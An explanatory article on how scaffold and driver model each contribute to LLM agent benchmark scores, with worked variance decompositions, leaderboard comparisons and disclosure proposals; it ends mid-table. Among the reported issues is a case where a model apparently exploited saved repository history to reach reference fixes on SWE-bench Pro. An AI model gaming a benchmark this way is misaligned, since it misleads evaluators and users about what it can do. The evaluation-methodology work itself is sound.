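# Separating the effects of the scaffold and the driver model in evaluations of LLM agents

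## What an agent's score is made of

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent combines such a model with software that turns some of its output into actions, such as editing a file or running a command. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for judging success. SWE-bench Verified, for instance, gives an agent bug reports from popular Python projects and counts a repair as correct if the failing tests now pass and the other tests still do. The agent's score is the percentage of bugs it repairs correctly. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) criticises the usual practice of reporting one such score for each model on each benchmark and crediting it to the model.

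An agent's score depends on more than the model. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, describes an agent as a model paired with the software around it. The model alone does not determine which actions are available, where the agent stores its earlier work or what happens after a failure.

The driver model, or just "the model", is the language model that the scaffold calls to choose the agent's next action. The scaffold is the software that builds the model's context (the text the model receives before each reply), runs its tool calls, handles errors and decides when to stop. Many papers call the scaffold a "harness", which can be confusing because the program that hands out tasks and grades the results is also called a harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls the first an "agent harness" and the second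 an "evaluation harness", and points out that anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating the agent harness and the model together. A system is one driver model in one scaffold with fixed settings.

### One task through the loop

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, part of the documentation for the company's coding agent Claude Code, describes a small job. A user asks for a fix to the failing tests in auth.ts. The scaffold sends the model this request with standing instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with a request to run the test command. It cannot run anything itself, so the scaffold runs the command and adds the output, which shows three failures, to the conversation. On the second turn, the model requests the source and test files, and the scaffold returns their contents. On the third, the model requests an edit and another test run, and all three tests pass. The model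 then replies in plain text with no tool request, so the scaffold ends the job.

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a study of agents on medical tasks, put this loop into symbols. A scaffold $h$ is three procedures: a context builder $C_h$, an update rule $U_h$ and a stopping rule $T_h$. At step $t$ the run has a state $s_t$, which holds the history, the files, any plan and the remaining budget. As long as $T_h(s_t) = 0$, the run continues, and each step has three parts. The context builder turns the state into a context:

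$$c_t = C_h(s_t).$$

The model $m$ answers with an action $a_t$, drawn at random from $\pi_m(c_t)$, its distribution of possible replies to that context:

$$a_t \sim \pi_m(c_t).$$

The update rule then carries out the action on the task $x$, which yields the next state and an observation $o_t$ (here, the test output):

$$(s_{t+1}, o_t) \sim U_h(s_t, a_t, x).$$

When the stopping rule ends the run, a grader gives the whole record a score between 0 and 1.

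The driver model appears only in the middle expression. The scaffold supplies the other two, and since each new state feeds into the next context, a small difference in an early step can change everything after it. The stopping rule alone can decide the outcome. Claude Code has no limit on turns or spending by default, but a user can set one. A cap of two tool-use turns would have ended the auth.ts job just before the edit, so the same model would have failed the task even with the same first two replies.

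Such limits vary a lot between products. Among the agents that Wang and colleagues tested, ZeroClaw has a default limit of about 11 rounds of tool use, after which it drops the tool list from the context, and OpenClaw has a default time limit of 900 seconds. The researchers raised these to 200 rounds and 3,600 seconds so that the agents could complete the tasks. Keeping the defaults could have lowered the score of every model they ran in either agent.

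### How far scaffolds differ

*Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) examines the source code of 13 open-source coding agents. The agents give the model between 0 and 37 tools to call. Among them, they use seven strategies for handling a history that is close to exceeding the context window, the most text a model can handle at once.

Three of the 13 show the range. mini-swe-agent is deliberately minimal. According to its PyPI page, *mini-swe-agent*, its core is about 100 lines of Python, and it is meant as a baseline that keeps attention on the model. Codex CLI is OpenAI's coding agent, and Bolin (2026) describes the internal workings of its loop in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. Moatless Tools searches a tree of possible repairs, much as a chess program searches moves.

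| | mini-swe-agent | Codex CLI | Moatless Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context builder | The whole history, unfiltered; one tool, a command line | Instructions written for the model in use, some 20 tools, and a history that the scaffold condenses past a set length | The most recent material first, up to a budget; typically about 15 tools |
| Update rule | Runs each command in a fresh process and appends the output | Runs commands in a sandbox; a second model rates the risk of each tool call from 0 to 100 and blocks those above 80 | Keeps edits in memory, scores the new branch and revises the scores of the branches above it |
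| Stopping rule | A submission, a preset limit, or a crash when the history overflows | A reply with no tool call | Several attempts can finish; a separate step selects the best |

A model's chance of recovering from an early bad edit depends on which of these three scaffolds it runs in. In mini-swe-agent and Codex CLI, the model has to detect and repair the error itself. In Moatless Tools, the scaffold can return to an earlier branch and continue from there, even if the model never detected the error. The scaffolds also handle long jobs differently. A long job can crash mini-swe-agent, while Codex CLI condenses the history and continues. Claude Code also condenses its history, but Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in a conversation may be lost in the summary.

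A scaffold's name does not always specify how it works, either. Rombaut found that Moatless Tools can drive the same one-step agent with a plain loop or with tree search, depending on the configuration. The border between model and scaffold is also less sharp than the symbols imply. Codex CLI carries instructions written for particular models, so changing the model also changes part of the prompt. Aider has 13 formats for file edits and picks one to suit the model. In the *MedicalHarness* study, when a scaffold summarises old history, the driver model writes the summary. Wang and colleagues adopt the convention that prompts, tool formats, retry rules and stopping rules all count as scaffold, and they run each scaffold as released apart from the few defaults they had to change. This is reasonable, but it means that "the same scaffold" can send different text to two models.

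### Splitting the score

Picture a grid with a row for each model and a column for each scaffold. Each entry is a cell, and each cell is one system. A repeated run of the same system on the same tasks is a replicate. Wang and colleagues write the score of model $m$ in scaffold $h$ on run $\sigma$, averaged over the tasks, as

$$\bar{y}_{mh\sigma} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh} + \varepsilon_{mh\sigma}.$$

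The grand mean $\mu$ is the average of every score in the grid. It mostly reflects how hard the tasks are for this group of systems. A model's main effect $\alpha_m$ is its average score over all scaffolds and runs, minus $\mu$. A scaffold's main effect $\beta_h$ is its average score over all models and runs, minus $\mu$.

The interaction $\gamma_{mh}$ is a cell's average minus the sum of those three terms. It is positive when a model and a scaffold do better together than expected from their separate averages, and negative when they do worse. The last term, $\varepsilon_{mh\sigma}$, is run noise, the difference between one run's score and its cell's average. The model's replies are sampled randomly, so an agent may solve a given task in nine runs out of ten, or in only half of them.

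Some invented numbers make this easier to follow. Each entry is the average percentage of tasks solved.

| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 60 |
| Model B | 70 | 30 |

The grand mean is 55. Model A averages 60 and model B averages 50, so their main effects are +5 and −5. Scaffolds 1 and 2 average 65 and 45, so their main effects are +10 and −10. Adding the main effects to the grand mean gives a predicted score of 55 − 5 + 10 = 60 for model B in scaffold 1. The actual score is 70, so the interaction in that cell is +10. Model A leads by 10 points on average, but it trails by 10 in scaffold 1 and leads by 30 in scaffold 2. The last two differences are conditional effects because each is measured within a single scaffold.

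Suppose that the 70 came from two runs that scored 74 and 66, so the run noise is +4 and −4. A researcher who had made only the first run would have written 74 in the table. The four extra points would have added one point each to the grand mean, model B's main effect, scaffold 1's main effect and the interaction. Without repeated runs, the researcher could not distinguish an interaction from run noise.

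Interactions have been found in practice, though often on weak evidence. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 were tested on customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ-bench in four scaffolds, with only a command-line flag changing between them. Sonnet completed one more task than Haiku in three of the scaffolds and three more in the fourth, a "few-shot" scaffold that adds worked examples to the prompt. If the effects of model and scaffold simply added up, the gap would have been the same in all four. But one task is worth about 0.067 of the score, which implies only about fifteen tasks, so a two-task difference between the gaps could easily be run-to-run noise.

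A footnote in METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) gives another case. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, mostly in two scaffolds of its own. ReAct is a simple loop of acting and reading the result. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before every step, several others propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals. Claude Opus 4.5 seemed to do better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, though METR calls the measurements preliminary.

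All these effects are relative to the grid they come from. The main effects of the models always sum to zero, so "+5" means five points above the average for these particular models and scaffolds. Adding a third scaffold may change every number. Any general claim about how much scaffolds matter also depends on the grid, including Wang and colleagues' finding that the scaffold and its interaction with the model made up about a quarter of the variation in theirs.

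### Three questions put to one number

People use an agent's score to decide which model is better, which scaffold is better, and which complete system to deploy. Each decision depends on a different part of the equation.

Someone comparing models wants the difference between two values of $\alpha$. The scaffold is a condition of measurement, and the interaction is a source of error because any advantage it gives one model may disappear in another scaffold. Someone comparing scaffolds wants the difference between two values of $\beta$, so the model becomes the condition of measurement and the interaction is still a source of error. Someone choosing a system to deploy needs only the cell's average, $\mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh}$, which includes the benefit of a good fit between model and scaffold. Whether the interaction is signal or error therefore depends on what is being measured.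 *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) takes this point from generalizability theory, a statistical framework for measurement in which the first step is to name the object of measurement.

The invented table shows that the answers can differ. Model A is better on average, but the best system is model B in scaffold 1. A leaderboard with that system at the top would be a sound guide for a buyer but would mislead a reader choosing a model to use in another scaffold.

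A buyer also has to consider cost, which can vary widely between scaffolds with similar scores. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, pass rates for a given model differed by at most 8 percentage points between scaffolds, and most of those gaps were too small to distinguish from zero. But the number of tokens (the units of text that providers bill for) used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

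Scaffolds also matter to safety evaluators, who test models for capabilities that could do serious harm, because a weak scaffold can make a capable model look harmless. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) uses the term "elicitation gap" for the difference between what a model can do and what its scaffold lets it do. On GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy varied by as much as 28 points across three scaffolds, so an evaluator who used the worst of the three would have underestimated the model by that much.

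For this purpose, the quantity of interest is closer to the maximum over scaffolds, $\max_h(\mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh})$, than to the average, which $\alpha_m$ reflects. Whoever gets hold of a model can put it in whatever scaffold suits it best. Testing can only give a lower bound on this maximum, since someone may later build a better scaffold. When METR judged that further development of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would pose low risk for the threats it studies, it relied on its own test results, the model's reasoning traces, and statements from OpenAI on matters including elicitation.

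METR has also checked whether its own scaffolds are weak by comparing them with two specialised products, Claude Code and Codex. Switching to these products made no statistically significant difference to the time horizons of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. A time horizon is roughly the length of task, in human working time, that an agent can complete half the time. The result is reassuring for those two models in the products as METR had set them up, but METR thought that minor changes, such as prompts against giving up early, might make the products perform moderately better.

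## Comparing complete agent systems

The most common comparison in agent evaluation is between two complete systems. One company reports a score for its new model in its own coding agent, a rival does the same, and readers take the higher score as a sign of the better model. The first system (A) runs model 1 in scaffold 1 and the second (B) runs model 2 in scaffold 2, so they share only the tasks.

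Let $y_{11}$ and $y_{22}$ be the average scores that A and B would reach over a very large number of runs, so that run noise drops out. Subtracting B's equation from A's removes the grand mean and leaves

$$y_{11} - y_{22} = (\alpha_1 - \alpha_2) + (\beta_1 - \beta_2) + (\gamma_{11} - \gamma_{22}).$$

The left side is one number that anyone can measure, but one equation cannot determine the three unknowns on the right side: the difference between the models, the difference between the scaffolds, and the difference between the two interactions. If the grid contains only these two models and two scaffolds, the interaction terms are equal and cancel, but two unknowns remain.

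Suppose A solves 60% of the tasks and B solves 50%. The table gives three possible pairs of scores for the two combinations of scaffold and model that nobody ran.

| Explanation | A (measured) | B (measured) | Model 1 in scaffold 2 | Model 2 in scaffold 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better model | 60 | 50 | 70 | 40 |
| Better scaffold | 60 | 50 | 40 | 70 |
| Good fit | 60 | 50 | 20 | 20 |

The gap between A and B is 10 points in all three rows. In the "better model" row, model 1 beats model 2 by 20 points in either scaffold, and scaffold 1 lowers either model's score by 10. In the "better scaffold" row, model 1 trails model 2 by 10 points in either scaffold, and scaffold 1 raises either model's score by 20. In the "good fit" row, each model does well only in its own scaffold, so model 1 leads by 40 points in scaffold 1 and trails by 30 in scaffold 2.

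Running more tasks or repeating the runs would not show which of the three explanations is correct. Four times as many tasks would cut the margin of error from the choice of tasks by about half, and repeated runs would average out the randomness in the model's sampling, so the 60 and the 50 would both be more certain. But every row of the table predicts exactly those two scores, so all three explanations would fit even a perfect measurement. Ruling one out requires testing one of the missing combinations of scaffold and model.

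### One model, several scores

How much this matters in practice depends on how much a model's score changes with the scaffold. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* gives an example from SWE-bench Pro, Scale AI's harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. According to the paper, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks in Scale's standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, a difference of 9.5 percentage points.

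The lower score is sound, since the benchmark's own page, Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, lists Opus 4.5 at 45.89 ± 3.60 on the 731 public tasks. The higher score, 55.4, is doubtful. The paper took it from a page by Morph (2026), a company that sells coding tools, and the page no longer lists it. A chart by Quesma (2026), a firm that audits benchmark results, includes 55.4 as a self-reported score as of April 6, 2026. But Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Opus 4.5 gives 51.6 with extended thinking and 52.0 without, each averaged over five trials.

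Outside tests of Opus 4.5 also produced scores below 55.4. *Auggie tops SWE-Bench Pro* (Joobandi, February 2026) reports tests by Augment Code, which sells an agent called Auggie. The model scored 49.75 in Claude Code, 50.21 in Cursor and 51.80 in Auggie. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), reports a score of 51.4 in Terminus 2, a plain scaffold that gives the model only a command line. The gap to Scale's result is therefore probably about 4 to 6 points, not 9.5.

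Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, provides a better-documented case. In entries dated May 1, 2026 on its version 2.1 leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 83.4 ± 2.2 in Codex CLI and 78.2 ± 2.4 in Terminus 2. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) reports two more scores for GPT-5.5, 88.0 from OpenAI and about 81 from Anthropic, which ran it with mini-swe-agent. Claude Opus 4.8 has a corresponding score for each of these, so readers can compare the gap between the two models across all of these results.

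| Comparison on Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's figures | 88.0 | 78.9 | 9.1 |
| Official leaderboard, each model in its maker's scaffold | 83.4 | 78.9 | 4.5 |
| Official leaderboard, both in Terminus 2 | 78.2 | 74.6 | 3.6 |
| Anthropic's runs, both in mini-swe-agent | about 81 | 82.7 | about −2 |

Every score has a margin of error of 2 points or more, so the two leaderboard rows are too close to tell apart, but the top and bottom rows are about 11 points apart. OpenAI's figure for Opus 4.8 is identical to the official score in Claude Code, so the top row probably compares OpenAI's own run of GPT-5.5 with a leaderboard entry for Opus 4.8.

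A scaffold's effect on the score varies by model, so a reader cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed number of points. In Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, a later copy of the results, moving from Terminus 2 to the model maker's own command-line agent raised GPT-5.4 mini's score by 29.2 points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 6.3, but lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 3.6. The newer GPT-6 Astra scored almost the same with both scaffolds, at 87.4 in Codex CLI and, according to Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), 87.27 in Terminus 2, although different organisations published these scores.

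The correction would not even carry over between versions of the benchmark. On version 2.0, Opus 4.6 scored 4.9 points lower in Claude Code than in Terminus 2. After the maintainers repaired 28 of the 89 tasks, it scored 6.3 points higher in Claude Code than in Terminus 2.

A developer's score for a model in its own scaffold can also differ from the score an outside evaluator gets. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3, reported 88.3 for the model on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in its own Kimi Code scaffold (Sukhareva, 2026, *How a Small Open Model Beat a Frontier LLM*). The evaluation company Artificial Analysis ran the model in a different scaffold and got 85.0. Kimi Code may not account for the 3.3-point difference, because a similar gap can appear without any change of scaffold. CAIS got 54.7 when it used OpenAI's own Codex CLI to try to reproduce the 57.7 that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4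 on SWE-bench Pro.

### Tuning the model and the scaffold together

Companies rarely build a scaffold and a model independently. Engineers write the prompts and choose the tools for one model, and the company may then train that model further to work well with them. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* that this co-optimisation makes products such as Claude Code and Codex unsuitable for comparing models. Testing a rival's model in such a product would mainly measure how well it works with software designed for another model.

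Small differences in how scaffolds handle tool requests can affect results. Some models request tools through a structured interface, while others write the request as text for the scaffold to parse. If a model adds a stray comma, a strict scaffold counts the request as a failure, while a lenient one repairs it. A team whose model often adds the comma will soon make its scaffold lenient, but a team whose model never does has no reason to.

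In the equation, co-optimisation raises $\gamma_{11}$ and $\gamma_{22}$, the interaction terms for the two systems that companies release. These increases cancel in the gap between the systems if both teams tune equally well, but if one team tunes better, its system gains an advantage that cannot be attributed to the model or the scaffold alone.

Published results tend to come from these tuned pairs. As of August 2026, Terminal-Bench's headline chart for version 3.0 has eight systems, six of which run a model in its maker's own scaffold. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex leads with 34.4%, just ahead of Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code with 33.8%. GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, comes last with 5.1%, also in Claude Code. We can't tell from the chart whether GLM 5.2 is the weakest of the eight models or a reasonable model in a scaffold that suits it badly.

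Direct evidence of co-optimisation is hard to get. CAIS found that GPT models consistently did better on SWE-bench Pro in Codex CLI than in Terminus 2, by about 4 points for GPT-5.4, 12 for GPT-5.4 mini and 25 for the older GPT-5. Co-optimisation would explain this pattern, but so would Codex CLI being a better scaffold for every model, and CAIS's comparison includes no Claude model in Codex CLI to test that. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cites more direct evidence from the software company LangChain, which found that a scaffold tuned around one model scored lower with another. However, the second model might have been weaker in any scaffold.

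CAIS's results also show how a gap between two companies' systems can mislead. The developers' own reports put GPT-5.4 ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 by 57.7 to 53.4, but with both models in Terminus 2, Opus 4.6 led by 56.7 to 50.5. The difference between the models moved by 10.5 points. GPT-5.4's gain from Codex CLI in CAIS's own tests accounts for 4.2 of these points. Another 3.0 come from CAIS's attempt to reproduce OpenAI's score, which fell short by that amount, and 3.3 come from Opus 4.6 scoring higher in CAIS's tests than in Anthropic's report. The measured change of scaffold therefore explains less than half of the reversal, and the rest may reflect hardware, time limits, settings or luck.

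When two agent systems have similar scores, settings alone can determine which ranks higher. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 reports that the model scored 59.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in Terminus 2, while GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 58.1 in Codex CLI. A footnote says that Opus 4.5 had a thinking budget of 128,000 tokens, and that with 64,000 it scored 57.8, which would have put it second. Anthropic discloses the different scaffold and says it could not reproduce GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's score because the model was not publicly available.

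### Reporting the best of several scaffolds

One response to co-optimisation is to try each model in several scaffolds and report its best score. According to a footnote that Sukhareva points to in Moonshot's results for Kimi K3, the company ran its own model in Kimi Code but reported each rival model's best score across scaffolds. This is generous to the rivals and avoids the complaint that Moonshot ran them in a bad scaffold. However, if the scaffold is chosen separately for each benchmark, a model's reported results may combine scores from several systems, and no user could get all of them from one product.

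Taking the best score across scaffolds also rewards luck. Suppose a model's true score is 80 in every scaffold, and run noise has a standard deviation of 2 points. A single run gives 80 on average, but the best of three runs, one per scaffold, averages 81.7, and the best of five averages 82.3. The extra points come only from picking the luckiest run. A developer who tries five scaffolds for its own model and only one for a rival model would give its own model an advantage of more than 2 points on average, on top of any real difference. Choosing the scaffold on one set of runs and reporting the score from a new set avoids this bias.

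Differences in engineering effort can affect scores far more than luck. Qwen3.6-27B, a small model with downloadable weights, was 2.4 points behind Claude Sonnet 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified by the official scores. An independent researcher then got it to 90.0 in Claude Code, 10.4 points above Sonnet 4.6's published score. Sukhareva doubts that the model is that good, since developers' anecdotes suggest otherwise. The result is evidence of what Qwen3.6-27B can do with a lot of engineering. To compare the two models, the researcher would have had to put the same work into Sonnet 4.6.

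### Choosing a product

A buyer choosing between systems A and B can use the difference in their performance without knowing how much of it comes from the scaffold and how much from the model. Migdał and Grabowski write in *Compare harnesses, not models* that for end customers, "harness vs. model is irrelevant". Zhu and colleagues want a standard scaffold for comparing models, but they agree that products are a separate matter and that companies should keep improving every part of them.

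Migdał and Grabowski's own example shows the strength and limits of this reply. Blitzy hired their employer, Quesma, to audit its score of 66.5% on SWE-bench Pro. The auditors re-ran Blitzy's solutions and searched its logs for signs of cheating, such as web searches or access to the reference fixes, and found nothing that would change the score. A buyer can reasonably conclude that Blitzy's product solves more of these tasks than GPT-5.4, which had the best "base model" score at 57.7%.

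The authors also argue that scaffolds matter more this year than switching between frontier models. The 8.8-point gap cannot support that, because the article does not name the models inside Blitzy, and GPT-5.4 also ran with a scaffold despite the "base model" label. They also examined nine tasks that Blitzy solved and GPT-5.4 did not, and found that most of GPT-5.4's attempts were nearly right. This helps explain those failures, but the sample leaves out any tasks that GPT-5.4 solved and Blitzy did not.

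Buyers need to know a system's speed and price as well as its score. Blitzy can spend hours or days analysing a codebase before it writes anything, and it is priced for large companies. A system's score also goes out of date when its scaffold or model changes. According to Morph, OpenAI removed GPT-5.4 from Codex on August 31, 2026, so customers can no longer buy the system that CAIS tested. That system's score is little help in predicting how the replacement model will do in Codex, because how much of the score was due to the old model is unknown.

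### Disclosing the scaffold

Several groups want developers to publish more about the scaffold behind each score. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* makes the most detailed proposal, a seven-part form called the Harness Card that would accompany every benchmark submission. The examples in the table come from the most elaborate scaffold in the paper's 3-by-3 experiment.

| Part of the card | What it should state | Example |
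|---|---|---|
| Execution | Where the agent runs, and its limits on time and steps | A Docker container, 50 steps, 120 seconds per step |
| Tool | The tools, their descriptions and the format of errors | Only tools relevant to the task, with structured error messages |
| Context | The size limit, and the rules for summaries, retrieval and memory | 32,000 tokens, summaries of old steps, retrieval of the five most relevant ones |
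| Scheduling | The loop, retries, delegation and stopping rule | Up to three attempts after a tool failure, and a return to an earlier state if needed |
| Observability | What the scaffold logs | The full record of the run, with the last ten saved states |
| Verification | Checks on the model's output | A self-check at each step and a detector for repeated actions |
| Governance | Permissions and points that need human approval | A list of permitted actions |

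Under the proposal, evaluators would, in addition to disclosure, run at least two models in at least two scaffolds, with the same tasks, computing environment and grading script. That would fill both missing cells in the invented table.

Zhu and colleagues want evaluators to standardise the scaffold instead of describing it. Under their framework, a benchmark would supply its instructions, tools and environment, and a shared scaffold would handle prompts, memory and tool calls in the same way for every model. Each release of the framework would have a version number, and evaluators would compare scores only within a version, as they do with MLPerf, a benchmark for AI hardware. A fixed reference scaffold would still inevitably suit some models better than others.

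The framework would also let researchers use their own scaffolds and still call the scores directly comparable, as long as they followed fixed rules for calling the model, running tools and storing memory. But two scaffolds could follow all these rules and have very different prompts. Zhu and colleagues contrast a prompt of about 200 words in one scaffold with one of about 2,000 in another.

A third proposal covers claims that AI systems have solved open problems in mathematics. *Detecting Scaling Factors Beyond the Model* separates the model and the scaffold from the "world", meaning the outside tools and information available to the agent, such as a proof checker. Its template records each part's identity, policy, budget and activity log. An audit that applied this template to public reports found that they lacked information needed to separate the model's contribution from that of its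 surroundings.

Better records would make scores easier to reproduce and expose plainly unequal comparisons, but they would not show how much of the gap between A and B comes from the model, the scaffold or their interaction. The cards would list how the scaffolds differ, but not how many points each difference is worth, so the equation would still have the same unknowns. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* is therefore too optimistic in suggesting that a reader with two cards could tell which of the three caused a difference in scores.

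Evaluators also cannot obtain some facts. Epoch AI, a research group that reports Terminal-Bench scores by model and agent together, notes that some agents adjust the model's reasoning effort in ways that outsiders can neither determine nor correct. A developer could also fill in a complete and accurate card for its best scaffold and never mention ten others that did worse. The Harness Card paper acknowledges that disclosure alone may not prevent such selective reporting.

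Disclosing that two models ran in different scaffolds alerts readers to the difference but doesn't separate its effect from the model's. Scale Labs' leaderboard lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 51.9 and Opus 4.5 at 45.9, with an asterisk indicating that only the newer model ran in mini-swe-agent. The 6-point gap may therefore come from the model, the scaffold or both. The scaffold could also have raised the newer model's score by exposing reference fixes. Morph describes a bug report from March 2026 in which Opus 4.6, running in mini-swe-agent, exploited the repository's saved history, which could contain the reference fix, in 21% of 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks. The developers closed the report within a week, but Scale has not published which build it used.

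The asterisk marks the problem but does not resolve it. CAIS came closer to resolving it by running both models in Terminus 2, after hiding the saved history and blocking access to GitHub. Opus 4.6 led by 5.3 points, so most of the gap on Scale's leaderboard may well be due to the model.

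## Swapping the model inside one scaffold, or the scaffold around one model

CAIS ran Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 in the same scaffold, so the 5.3-point gap between them cannot come from a difference in scaffolds. Changing the model while the scaffold stays the same is a driver swap. In the equation for a cell's score, a driver swap from model 1 to model 2 in scaffold $h$ gives

$$y_{2h} - y_{1h} = (\alpha_2 - \alpha_1) + (\gamma_{2h} - \gamma_{1h}).$$

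Subtracting one system's score from the other's cancels the grand mean and the scaffold's main effect, which both systems share, but leaves the two interactions between model and scaffold. The result is a conditional effect specific to that scaffold, and it may be larger or smaller than model 2's average advantage over all scaffolds. Changing the scaffold around one model likewise gives the difference between two scaffolds for that model only.

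### Splitting a gap of 25 points

Suppose a company replaces its coding agent. The old agent runs model 1 in scaffold 1 and solves 50% of a benchmark's tasks, while the new one runs model 2 in scaffold 2 and solves 75%. The table also includes the two mixed systems, model 1 in scaffold 2 and model 2 in scaffold 1. Each score is averaged over enough runs to make run noise negligible.

| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 | Gain from scaffold 2 |
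|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| Model 2 | 55 | 75 | 20 |
| Gain from model 2 | 5 | 15 | |

The company wants to know how much of the 25-point gain came from the new model. One engineer puts the new model in the old scaffold and gets 55. She credits the model with 5 points and the scaffold with the other 20. A colleague puts the old model in the new scaffold and gets 60. He credits the scaffold with 10 points and the model with the other 15.

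Neither has made a mistake. Each has three of the four cells, and each split adds up to 25. They disagree because she changed the model first and he changed the scaffold first, and switching to the new model adds three times as much in the new scaffold as in the old one. She could not have known from her three numbers that his would give a different answer.

With all four cells, they can average the gains from each swap. The new model adds an average of (5 + 15) / 2 = 10 points and the new scaffold (10 + 20) / 2 = 15, which again adds up to 25. They can also measure the interaction as a "difference of differences" by subtracting one of the gains from swapping the model from the other, 15 − 5 = 10. The gains from swapping the scaffold give the same result, 20 − 10 = 10. If the interaction were zero, the two engineers' original estimates would have agreed.

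The averages are not always the numbers to use. The new model's average gain of 10 points gives the two scaffolds equal weight, but if the company will never go back to scaffold 1, the relevant gain is the 15 points with scaffold 2.

The Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard contains a real grid of this kind for two Google models. In Terminus 2, Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.4 and the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 70.3. In Google's own Gemini CLI, they scored 66.3 and 70.7. The newer model was therefore 4.1 points worse in Terminus 2 and 4.4 points better in Gemini CLI, for an average difference close to zero. Each gap barely exceeds the margin of error for comparing two such scores, roughly 4 points, so some of the reversal may be noise.

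### Reference scaffolds

Evaluators who want to compare many models usually don't have the resources to run each one in several scaffolds, so they often pick one reference scaffold and run every model in it. These driver swaps all fall in a single column of the grid of models and scaffolds.

The SWE-bench team uses mini-SWE-agent as a common scaffold for an "apples-to-apples comparison" of models. Every model gets the same configuration and only a command line. The team occasionally makes general fixes and clarifies the prompt, but does not tune the set-up to raise scores.

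Terminal-Bench's *Terminus* (2025) introduced the predecessor of Terminus 2 and explained why products such as Claude Code and Codex CLI are poorly suited to measuring models. Some stop to ask a user for approval. Their makers may have designed them around the strengths and limits of their own models. The announcement also listed Claude Code's restriction to Anthropic's models as a problem, but evaluators now get around it with software that translates between the product and other companies' models. Finally, these products run inside the task's environment, so a broken installation that the agent is supposed to repair can break the agent too. Terminus runs outside the environment, and its only tool is a terminal session to which it sends keystrokes.

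Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, from December 2025, argues that the right scaffold depends on the purpose of the evaluation. To compare models, a standardised scaffold like mini-SWE-agent is usually enough. Customising the scaffold for each model makes direct comparison difficult and risks tuning the scaffold to the benchmark. To measure what the best systems can do, evaluators need leading products such as Claude Code. Switching scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

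A driver swap requires the same scaffold version, because scaffolds that share a name can behave differently. Version 1 of mini-SWE-agent searches the model's text for a command, while version 2 uses the model's built-in format for tool requests. Version 1 also set the sampling temperature to zero where it could, and version 2 leaves it at the default. The SWE-bench team warns that results from the two versions are not necessarily comparable.

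The standard set-up on Scale Labs' SWE-bench Pro leaderboard, often called the SEAL scaffold, varies between entries. Scale ran the original models in SWE-agent, the larger program from which mini-SWE-agent descends, but ran the current top five in mini-SWE-agent. Some entries had a spending cap and a limit of 50 turns, while the others had a limit of 250 turns and no spending cap. GPT-5 scored 23.3% in Scale's first account of the results and 41.8% in the current table, probably because of the looser limits and a higher reasoning setting. A reader can treat the gaps among the top five as driver swaps, but the gap between fifth place (Gemini 3.1 Pro, 46.1%) and sixth (Claude Opus 4.5, 45.9%) is a difference between whole systems.

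Changing the model can also change the service that runs it, so a difference in scores under a fixed scaffold may come from the provider rather than the model. Epoch AI found that some providers of downloadable models returned empty or truncated replies, and that this affected newer models more than established ones. One provider never received the reasoning setting for the model GPT-OSS, so its low, medium and high settings all performed the same. The Chinese company MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own interface and the standard one.

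### Can a reference scaffold be neutral?

The usual objection to reference scaffolds is that any fixed scaffold suits some models better than others. In the invented table, an evaluator who standardises on scaffold 1 reports a 5-point lead for model 2, and one who standardises on scaffold 2 reports a 15-point lead, though both treat the models identically. Terminal-Bench kept Terminus "intentionally simple" to avoid favouring any model, but even a simple scaffold with only a command line favours models trained heavily on command-line use.

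The best evidence for the objection comes from models trained further on recordings of agents at work. Most public recordings come from one open-source scaffold, OpenHands. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) compared such models with their base models on SWE-bench Verified in four scaffolds. Here are the percentages of tasks solved for three of the six models. The OpenHands scores for SWE-Lego and SERA are previously reported figures.

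| | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (base model) | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego (trained on OpenHands recordings) | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
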